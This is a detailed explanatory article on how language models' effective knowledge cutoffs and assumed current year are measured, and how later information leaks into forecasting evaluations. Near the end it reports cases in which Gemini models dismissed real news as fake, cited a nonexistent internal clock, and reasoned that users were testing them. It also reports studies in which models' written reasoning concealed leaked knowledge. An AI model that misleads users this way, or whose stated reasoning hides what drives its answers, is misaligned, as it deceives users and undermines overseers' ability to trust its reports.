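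The team also used the Brier score to measure how much the leaked pages improved forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

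On 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any documents and 0.242 with pages free of later information, where lower is better. With the pages rated 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract). The clean pages barely helped, so a researcher who trusted the filter would have mistaken leaked answers for forecasting skill. But the team chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page with the answer, so the average effect over all questions is probably smaller. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

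### How later information gets past a date filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four mechanisms. The simplest is an update to the page. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile launches that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023.

A page's related content can also leak later information. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text was harmless, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the article's date would not have caught this, because the date was correct.

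Sometimes the metadata is wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page with a listed last update of 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A corpus pipeline that uses the modification date as a safety check would accept this page.

The fourth mechanism is an informative absence. One question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that included no such war, so a model could reasonably infer that the answer was no. An older signal would have worked here, since the page's address contains "2025/06".

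Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, had already collected similar cases by hand, including a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. They also found that a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Better dating can't solve this problem, because the choice of pages would reflect later events even if every page had the right date.

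El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen, dated copies of the web instead, though they didn't test this. If the copies were crawled before the cutoff, this rules out all four mechanisms. The collection would be smaller, however, because it would exclude pages that existed before the cutoff but that the crawler reached only later. A training corpus sorted by publication date would have the same errors as the search engines, but they would be harder to notice because a corpus has no forecast score that suddenly looks too good.

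### Dating the van page part by part

A builder who wants to date the van page can check its metadata, which gives a publication date of 6 September 2021 and a last-modified date of 2 November 2022. The Last-Modified header matches the crawl time on 14 March 2024, so it adds no information. The Internet Archive has 60 captures of the page, including four from the same month.

The review is easier to date. If the metadata is right, somebody wrote it in September 2021 and may have revised it until November 2022. To check this, the builder can look for the first archived copy with the current wording. The archive's website can compare two versions of a page, but, as inkdroid's *Memento Bisect* (2023) explains, finding when a change happened still means searching the versions by hand. A program can instead use binary search. It opens the middle capture, checks whether the wording is there, and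 discards the half that can't contain the change. This takes about six lookups for 60 captures. SalahEldeen and Nelson needed fewer than 15 lookups for a page with more than 23,000 captures.

For the price, working outwards from the crawl date is safer than binary search, which assumes that a text appears once and then stays, because a price can return to an earlier value. The captures from 12 and 19 March also show $41,200, while those from 11 and 21 March show other prices. These four lookups place the start of the $41,200 price between 11 and 12 March and its end between 19 and 21 March, provided the price didn't change and change back between captures.

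The headlines in the "Latest stories" box link to articles whose URLs contain dates from 11 to 14 March. Each headline was news between its article's date and the crawl date.

| Part of the page | Evidence | Date range |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Metadata, checked against archived copies | Written 6 September 2021 to 2 November 2022 |
| Price box, $41,200 | Crawl date and four nearby captures | True from 12 to 19 March 2024 at least, 11 to 21 March at most |
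| "Latest stories" | Dates in the linked addresses, crawl date | Current from 11 to 14 March 2024 |

No one has published how much work it would take to label a corpus at this level, but a rough estimate is possible. Common Crawl fetched 2.16 billion pages for its December 2025 snapshot alone. Ten archive lookups per page would make 21.6 billion lookups, which would take 250 days at 1,000 a second, if the archive could handle that many requests. Many pages would have too few captures to be worth looking up.

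Splitting the pages into parts costs money too. The snapshot is 364 tebibytes uncompressed, or about 100 trillion tokens at four bytes each. If a cheap language model cost $0.10 per million tokens, reading all of it would cost around $10 million. Reading only the extracted text, at 1,500 tokens a page, would cost about $324,000, but by then the extractor may have removed the boundaries between the parts. The site-by-site extraction settings that Liu and Srikanth propose would be cheaper. The snapshot covers 36 million registered domains, with about 60 pages each, so a model that read only five pages from each would read roughly a twelfth of the pages.

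For a whole corpus, it is probably enough to give the main article its publication date and everything else on the page the crawl date. On the van page, this dates the review to September 2021 and the price and headlines to 14 March 2024. This simpler rule doesn't record when the price took effect or stopped applying, but it needs no archive lookups, only an extractor that separates the article from the rest of the page. The full procedure makes more sense for a few thousand pages, for example to build a test set of dated prices.

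## Measuring where a model's knowledge really ends

People who use a model usually can't see its training text, so the only date they have is the reported cutoff. Researchers have developed tests that estimate how recent a model's knowledge really is without access to that text.

### One date for many sources

Anthropic reports a cutoff of June 2026 for all its current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. NVIDIA gives January 2025 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download.

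Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the same cutoff without the warning. Google built the newer model on the older one, so the older one probably has the same gap.

Users can't tell from a reported cutoff how much of the training text dates from shortly before it, or which version of a changing page the model learned best. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code. For each source, the paper defines the effective cutoff as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. One model can therefore have an effective cutoff of 2022 for tax law and 2019 for Wikipedia.

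### The perplexity test

To find the best-matching version, Cheng and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

Training minimises the same sum, so a text that resembles much of the training data tends to have a low perplexity. If a model gave every token in the text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens.

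The test for Wikipedia works as follows:

1. Take 5,000 of the most edited pages and collect one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. That makes 85 versions per page.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that was only a redirect that month.
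4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If pₘ is the average for month m, the rescaled value is (pₘ − min) / (max − min).
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

Rescaling lets researchers plot different models on one chart and doesn't move the minimum. But it stretches a nearly flat curve to the same height as a steep one, so the chart doesn't show how much a model's best month differs from its other months.

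The test needs many pages because one outdated fact barely changes a page's perplexity. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the football coach named in the 2019 version of a page and 0.05 to the one named in the 2023 version, the newer version's perplexity is only about 0.5% higher. Cheng and colleagues got consistent results with as few as 100 pages, but the curves became less reliable with 50.

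The test worked well on models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on the versions from that month. The original RedPajama corpus includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but models trained on it had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the test on New York Times articles, 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Newspapers add new articles and rarely change old ones, so a rise in perplexity marks a cutoff. For models whose web text ended in 2020, the rise came in early 2020, as expected. The large mismatches appeared on Wikipedia, where new text replaces old. Price tables and rankings change in the same way, but much faster.

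### Why the newest copy lost

To explain the RedPajama result, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of their Wikipedia pages. For each page, they retrieved the ten most similar texts and compared each with all 85 versions of the page. If a text was at least 80% the same as some version, they assigned it to the month of the version it matched best. Over 80% of the Wikipedia copies in RedPajama were from before 2023, and most of them clustered around the date at which perplexity was lowest.

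One reason a model's knowledge can end earlier than its training data's date suggests is that new web snapshots contain old text. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and never update them. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, but a model trained only on RefinedWeb still best matched Wikipedia versions from around January 2020. RedPajama also includes C4, which can't contain anything newer than its April 2019 snapshot.

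The other cause is that deduplication missed some near-duplicates. RefinedWeb contains two copies of a passage on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. One version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler appears ten times in RedPajama's Common Crawl text. The complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contributes each page only once, so older versions of a page outnumber the 2023 version.

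A comparison between two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, supports the idea that the number of copies matters. The Pile's builders deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and standard Pythia's curve has a sharp minimum in that month. The other version, trained on the Pile after deduplication removed the extra copies, has no sharp minimum and an earlier effective cutoff. This shows the effect of deleting deliberate copies of new text, not of missing accidental copies of old text. But it is good evidence that the balance between old and new copies sets the effective cutoff, and it suggests repeating the newest version on purpose as a remedy.

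### An example with 130 copies

Suppose a fact changes every year and a corpus that ends in 2022 contains 130 statements of it. If the model reproduces these frequencies exactly, its answers are distributed like this:

| Year in which the answer was true | Copies | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 15% |
| 2019 | 30 | 23% |
| 2020 | 40 | 31% |
| 2021 | 30 | 23% |
| 2022 | 10 | 8% |

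The model's reported cutoff would be 2022, but its effective cutoff for this fact would be 2020. Sampling answers from these probabilities would give an out-of-date answer 92% of the time. Always choosing the most probable answer, as many evaluations do, would give the 2020 answer every time.

Including the 2022 text three times, as the Pile's builders did with Wikipedia, raises the 2022 answer to 30 copies out of 150, or 20%. The 2020 answer is still the most common, at 27%. The 2022 answer moves ahead only when the builder includes the 2022 text five times.

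Real models don't follow total counts this closely, partly because the order of training matters. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained first on general web text and then on a smaller, better selection. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by the models' verb tenses moved forward by two years between these stages, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The text itself also shifted later between the stages. The second stage therefore outweighed a much larger amount of older text, and a count over the whole corpus would have given too early a date.

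A model's answer also depends on fine-tuning and on the wording of the question, since adding a date can bring out a newer answer. van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, each phrased in three ways. The base models gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time and an invented one 15% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer 54% of the time, and current answers rose to 25%. The training text about the Olympics presumably changed little between the two tests, so how often each answer appears in that text can't alone explain the difference.

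### How the perplexity test has held up

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the test from *Dated Data* on five newer models, all with training data up to December 2023. The test put the effective cutoffs of the two OLMo 2 models at September and October 2018, those of two Llama models at May 2019, and that of a third Llama model at November 2020. The large gap between reported and effective cutoffs therefore wasn't unique to RedPajama. The finding that Llama 2's answers best matched those of 2019 also supports this.

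However, the estimated cutoffs for the two sizes of Llama 3.2 were 18 months apart. Cheng and colleagues had found that different sizes of the same model reached their minimum at the same date, so the newer result is a reason for caution. A flat curve with several similar low points could produce this gap.

van Adrichem and colleagues also used the test to estimate when a model's training data ends. Over 13 base models, including eight whose dates they took from *Dated Data*, it was wrong by 2.71 years on average. Their own test, based on verb tenses, was wrong by 0.85 years. The average for the perplexity test combines two very different groups. The five models trained on versions of the Pile are off by six months each, and the other eight by about four years.

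Some of the error comes from how the test was applied. The Wikipedia versions stop in April 2023, so the test misses a December 2023 cutoff by at least eight months. For three of the five Pile models, however, the true error is probably larger than reported. These three are deduplicated versions of Pythia, but their listed date of March 2020 seems to come from the curve for standard Pythia, and Cheng and colleagues found an earlier minimum for the deduplicated version.

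But most of the 2.71 years is the gap the test was designed to find. A model can have training data up to December 2023 and still best match Wikipedia as it was in 2019. The perplexity test is therefore a poor way to find where the training data ends, though it is useful for finding which version of a source the model learned.

### Asking about dated events

The perplexity test needs the probability of every token in a text, and companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't provide those probabilities. For those models, researchers ask about dated events and look for the date after which the answers get worse.

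*LLMLagBench* has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from newspaper articles, and people selected those that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. The tested model may answer "I don't know". Another model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

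A program then sorts the scores by event date and looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. It uses an algorithm called PELT, which in its usual form for averages minimises

Σₖ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳₖ)² + βK.

Here yᵢ is the score on question i, ȳₖ is the average score in segment k, and K is the number of changepoints. More changepoints always improve the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty β for each one and keeps it only if it improves the fit by more than β. Because the algorithm doesn't fix K in advance, it can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

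By October 2025 the benchmark covered 35 models, including these:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's answer when asked | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
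| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | None published | December 2023 | February 2023, July 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its reported cutoff is close to the second drop but does not reflect the first. *LLMLagBench* suggests that the model's main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text.

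That explanation is plausible for a single model, and Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 3.7 Flash shows that partial cutoffs exist. But eleven of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a news source that many developers use may have become scarcer. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no drop in early 2023. Somebody could test these explanations by running the same models on questions from other newspapers.

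Refusals also make it hard to measure where a model's knowledge ends. Paleka and colleagues report that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o denied knowing about any event after October 2023, its official cutoff. They also note that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-4o refused 99% of questions after its changepoint. The benchmark's date therefore marks the point after which GPT-4o stopped answering questions about events, and the model's training text may run later. *TiEBe* (2025), another test of knowledge of world events, found that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff.

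Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. In the table, gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI declares. Scoring a model's answers separately from its claims about what it knows avoids some of the confusion. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests models on 1,340 facts that they could guess correctly about 27% of the time, then asks in separate prompts whether they know the facts.

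### What older data costs

How much a gap of several years matters depends on the task. In an early measurement, *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for eight tasks with training data from different periods. For each task they used the same test period and the same amount of training data, so differences in the score came mainly from the age of the data.

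Over five years, the loss ranged from about 1 point to 40 points of F1 on a scale of 100. They also fitted a straight line through the results for each task to estimate the average loss per year:

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Telling Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones | 7.72 |
| Telling which of three outlets published an article | 5.46 |
| Summarising news (a different score, Rouge-L) | 1.38 |
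| Predicting the star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The words people use to praise a restaurant change slowly, whereas politicians turn to new subjects every year. But some of the drop in performance on the tweets came from a change in the mix of parties, not from outdated knowledge. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a classifier trained on the older tweets would have been biased toward labeling tweets as Republican.

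These figures are for small classifiers and summarisers, not assistants that answer questions from memory, and they can't be applied to current models. But they show that the age of the data alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose.

### Choosing a test

For an open-weight model, the perplexity test is best for finding which version of a source the model absorbed. One hundred pages with 85 monthly versions each come to about 4.4 million tokens, which takes little compute with a small model. The verb-tense test is better for estimating when the pretraining data ends. Neither test shows what the model will answer in practice, so a developer who plans to deploy it should also ask it dated questions.

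The perplexity test would need a change to work on price pages. Most of the text on the electric van's page stays the same from week to week, and the price is only a few tokens long, so it would barely affect perplexity averaged over 512 tokens. A tester could take archived copies with known dates, give the model the text up to the price, and measure the perplexity of the price alone. The copies would have to come from many products, because one van's price could match the model's prediction by chance.

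For a closed model, the practical method is to ask questions tied to specific dates. The tester should turn off web search and remove any date or recent news from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As Paleka and colleagues point out, the system prompt can leak information from after the cutoff. The tester should also count refusals separately from wrong answers and include some multiple-choice questions, which may reveal knowledge that the model otherwise declines to give.

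The number of questions limits how small a drop the test can detect. With 30 right-or-wrong questions a month, each month's accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse from 70% to 10%. A partial cutoff like the one in Claude Sonnet 4, where the average score fell from about 62% of the maximum to 47%, would be clear only with several months of questions on each side of the cutoff.

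The questions should also match the intended use. A model that can answer news questions up to March 2026 may still give prices from 2024, so a shopping assistant needs to be tested on prices from known dates. If there is no time to test, the release date of an open-weight model is a safe upper limit on its knowledge, because its weights can't contain anything newer. The release date is less reliable for a closed model, which the developer may update later.

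## Finding out what year a model assumes, and what telling it the date changes

A model may know about events up to one date but assume that today is a different date. It has no internal clock, so unless the surrounding software supplies the date, any year it uses comes from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model assumes in two ways. The declared year is the one the model gives when asked what year it is. The implied year is the one at which its verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future.

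In a fine-tuned assistant the two usually agree to within a year or so. The experiments suggest that the model doesn't store them as a single date that a developer could update, because most ways of changing one year leave the other almost unchanged.

### Reading the year from a verb

The test for the implied year gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and reads off the probabilities of the next word. After 1960, a model will nearly always prefer "was" or "were". After 2050, it prefers "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first year y for which

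P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will),

where each probability is for the word that follows "In y there". Present and future count together because "In 2025 there is" can go on to mention an election that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a model gives the past forms a total of 0.55 after 2022 and 0.41 after 2023, and the other forms 0.38 and 0.50. Its implied year is then 2023.

The average error of 0.85 years mentioned earlier covers 13 base models. The implied year was exactly right for four of them, one year off for seven and two years off for two. Eight of the nine misses were too early. When the team added a month to the prompt, the average error fell to nine months. More than half of that error comes from the larger OLMo 2, whose implied date was January 2029. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

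Six other openings gave a similar switch, and so did twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2019".

But the switch does seem to need a written year. When the team replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events as late as 2028. So the test measures how a model treats the number 2028, and is weak evidence of whether the model can work out that a named event is in the future.

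To find out where the implied year comes from, the team counted phrases in samples of OLMo 2's training text. One count covered the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other covered any sentence that contained "in [year]" and one of those verbs. Under the same rule, the exact-phrase count gives 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second, while the sentence count gives 2017 and 2023. The models' implied years also moved forward between the stages, and their verb probabilities were closer to the counts than to a baseline that ignored the year.

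This suggests that an undated snapshot can still affect which year a model assumes it is. A page saved in 2019 that says "In 2019 there are twelve electric vans on the market" adds another present-tense example for 2019, however late it enters the corpus. Such pages might explain why most of the misses were too early, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

### Asking for the year

To measure the declared year, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts and averaged the years in the answers. They gave base models openings to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and gave fine-tuned models questions or instructions.

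Base models have no stable answer to what year it is. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. The larger model's averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of about four years. Both models assigned their answers a probability of only about 6%. After the first round of fine-tuning, both answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%.

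The fine-tuning data could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions, or through the years it contains, of which 2023 is the most common. To separate the two, the team fine-tuned the smaller model again without any example that included a number of 1000 or more, which removed about a quarter of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 whenever it named a year, while a control model trained on the full data gave 2023. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the model give the same year consistently, but it gave the correct year only when the fine-tuning data included years.

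The team then shifted every four-digit number in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount. In eight models, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years ahead, the declared year was always within one year of the target. A developer who reuses old example conversations could therefore give a new model an old declared year, even if the rest of its training text is recent.

### Trying to move both years

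The team tried three ways of changing the year a model assumes. The easiest is a system prompt that says "The current year is" followed by the target year. They tested this with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The second is the fine-tuning on shifted years just described. The third is weight editing, which calculates a small change to selected weights so that the model continues a given prompt differently. One edit targeted the sentence "The current year is", and another targeted many pairs of years and verb tenses.

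All the results in this table are for versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights:

| Method | Declared year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after ordinary fine-tuning | Correct for 50.7% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.4% |
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with a line giving the year | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all 8 targets | Correct for 1 of 8, within three years for 3 |
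| Editing the declared year | Correct for all 8 targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the implied year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Correct for 5 of 8, within six years for all |

The first two rows show that fine-tuning with a line that gives the year reduced the average error from 6.8 years to less than half a year. That line always gave 2023, but the model also copied years it had never seen there, so it must have learned to copy the year from the prompt.

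The 1.7% understates how well prompting would work in practice, because most of the 351 targets are years no developer would need. With a system prompt, the implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the six correct targets that make up the 1.7% must all be among the twelve in that range. This means that for years close to the end of the training data, the prompt gave exactly the right implied year about half the time. One of the six could be a coincidence, since an implied year that never moved would still match one target. Even so, a model with data to 2023 that is told it is 2026 has a much better chance of implying the right year than 1.7% suggests.

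Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. The team gave the same kind of system prompt to nine models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Declared year correct | Implied year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

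Qwen3.5-27B did best on both measures. More than half of its 351 targets were correct, so its implied year must have moved far outside the range where OLMo's stayed. Pretraining therefore probably doesn't permanently fix the implied year. Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### What happens inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the parts of the larger OLMo 2 model that produce each year. In each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The team ran the model on two sentences, one with a past year and one with a future year. They then copied a single component of the list for the year's last token from one run into the other and checked whether the verb changed tense.

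It did with the right component, from the 4th layer to the 22nd, while a randomly chosen component had no effect. The component therefore works much like a switch that marks a year as past or future. In the early layers it also worked with numbers taken from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789", but this effect faded in later layers. The model therefore seems to mark anything that looks like a year in the early layers.

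To find what determines the year a model declares, the team switched off small parts of the network one at a time and measured how much the answer changed. They found no single part that controlled the year. The parts that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and the most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

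This plausibly explains why editing one year doesn't change the other. But the team traced the parts in one model and made the edits in a smaller one. They also found no common mechanism using only one method, which could have missed one.

It is also unclear how much the implied year matters to users. The largest model in these tests has 27 billion weights, and the study did not show that a wrong implied year makes ordinary answers worse. A model told that it is October 2026 might still write that a van "will go on sale in 2025", which a reader would probably notice. Treating an old sales forecast as a statement about the future would be more serious, but that is untested speculation.

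### Answering as of an earlier date

Sometimes a user wants the model to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date. A historian might ask what people in 2018 expected. A researcher testing a model's forecasting might want to use events already in its training data, which works only if the model can ignore how they turned out.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether an instruction is enough. Their prompts give a date on which the model's memory supposedly ends and tell it to assume that it never learned anything later, even if the information seems obvious. They used three sets of questions with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o:

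| Questions | Example, with the pretended cutoff | Answer wanted | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 direct facts | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| 303 word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| 689 consequences of later events | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The pandemic delayed the Olympics from 2020 to 2021. Somebody in 2018 would have said 2020, but the question doesn't mention the pandemic, so its wording gives the model no sign that the answer depends on a later event. The same would apply to the electric van. The question "What did the van cost in March 2024?" includes the date that matters, but an answer about whether the van was a good buy in March 2024 may draw on a price cut from the following year without mentioning it.

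Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the third set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

One might expect that telling an ordinary model to think step by step would help in the same way. It mostly didn't for Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. They had more success with two short additions to the cutoff prompt. In the first, which they call self-recall, the model writes one sentence restating its cutoff. In the second, question-recall, it writes one sentence of relevant facts from before the cutoff, each with its year. The table shows how often the models chose the right answer to questions about the consequences of later events:

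| Model | Cutoff prompt alone | With "think step by step" | With both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to mention the event it is supposed to ignore. A model that reasons about the Tokyo Olympics will probably soon mention the pandemic. The recall sentences are short and start from the cutoff, so they give the model less opportunity to mention such an event.

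They also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the 13th. The model has to pretend that its knowledge ends zero to nine years before an event, then say whether the event ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the cutoff prompt alone and 89.5% with both recall sentences. On this test, step-by-step thinking also helped, raising the score to 82.2%, perhaps because the model brings up the event's date and can then compare it with the cutoff. But the right answer under a cutoff is always "no", so a prompt that only made the model say "no" more often would also score well.

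The percentages depend heavily on the setup. With the same basic prompt, and counting any change of answer as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the questions about consequences in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% in Asai and colleagues' study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

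### Hidden knowledge in a forecast

A model can answer as somebody in 2018 would have and still be influenced by what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for this influence in probabilities. They gave nine models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' reported cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest. They prompted the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

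If the instruction worked, a model would forecast both groups equally well, because it would have to treat all the outcomes as unknown. The team measured the difference in the average Brier score, for which lower is better:

gap = average score on later questions − average score on earlier questions.

The instruction closed 48% of the original gap. It worked much better for business questions, where it closed 91%, than for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage, which makes their outcomes harder to suppress. By the same logic, an obscure van price might be easier to suppress than an election result, though the study has no questions of that kind.

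Later questions might simply be harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is good evidence that leaked knowledge causes much of the gap, although it comes from one pair of models.

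Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the leak. Under the cutoff instruction, more than 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything later than the cutoff, yet the forecasts were still too good. The three models trained for reasoning made slightly fewer such references than the other six but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067.

Reasoning models did better in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, but that study measures something different. Gao and colleagues check whether a model switches to the other answer. A model can learn to do that and still put its probability suspiciously close to the true outcome. Both studies also tested few reasoning models, two in one and three in the other. For a user who wants a direct question answered as of an earlier date, the instruction is often good enough. A researcher who wants to measure forecasting skill should use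 events from after the model's cutoff.

### Models that reject the date

The models in the experiments so far at least tried to follow the date in the prompt, but in several published conversations, Google's Gemini models disputed it.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, describes an early case. A user was working on a script in April 2025, and the model's reasoning described the dates in the output as "far in the future" and gave a fault in the user's clock as the probable cause. When the user said that it was 3 April 2025, the reasoning listed a typing error as the most likely explanation, and the reply gave the year as 2024, citing an "internal system clock" that the model does not have.

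This error can waste time. Another user in the thread described troubleshooting a computer network while the model repeatedly attributed the problem to a wrong date. Others pointed out that models in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, can't look up the date because they have no tools by default, while the consumer app gave it correctly.

The best-known case is Andrej Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3 about whether it was 2025. According to Karpathy's account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model news articles, images and image search results, and it called them all fake. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and cited small details in thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the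 tool was on, the model confirmed the headlines it had rejected.

Karpathy suspected that Google had supplied an early version with a "stale system prompt", but his account doesn't establish whether that prompt contained an old date. If it did, the model was partly following its instructions, and the episode would be weaker evidence about its training.

A stale prompt can't explain the later examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (Kaufman, 2026). In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had search, and at least one of the excerpts shows that it also had the correct date. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. Asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it took the search results as signs of "alternate reality or satire" because they contained 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When Kaufman asked about the leading language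 models, it reasoned about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as if they were fictional projections.

In another excerpt, the model's reasoning concluded that the search results were simulated and that the user was testing how it handles invented scenarios. The model had read the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, correctly, but cited it as support for that conclusion. A developer who checked only whether the model could repeat the date would have missed the problem.

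People shared these individual conversations because they were strange, and the accounts don't show how often the problem occurs. They also involve only Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and Google has released newer models since. The forecasting experiments suggest that the reasoning text may not show exactly how the model arrived at its answer. Kaufman's examples do show that the problem uses extra time and tokens, even when the answer is right.

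### Why real news can look invented

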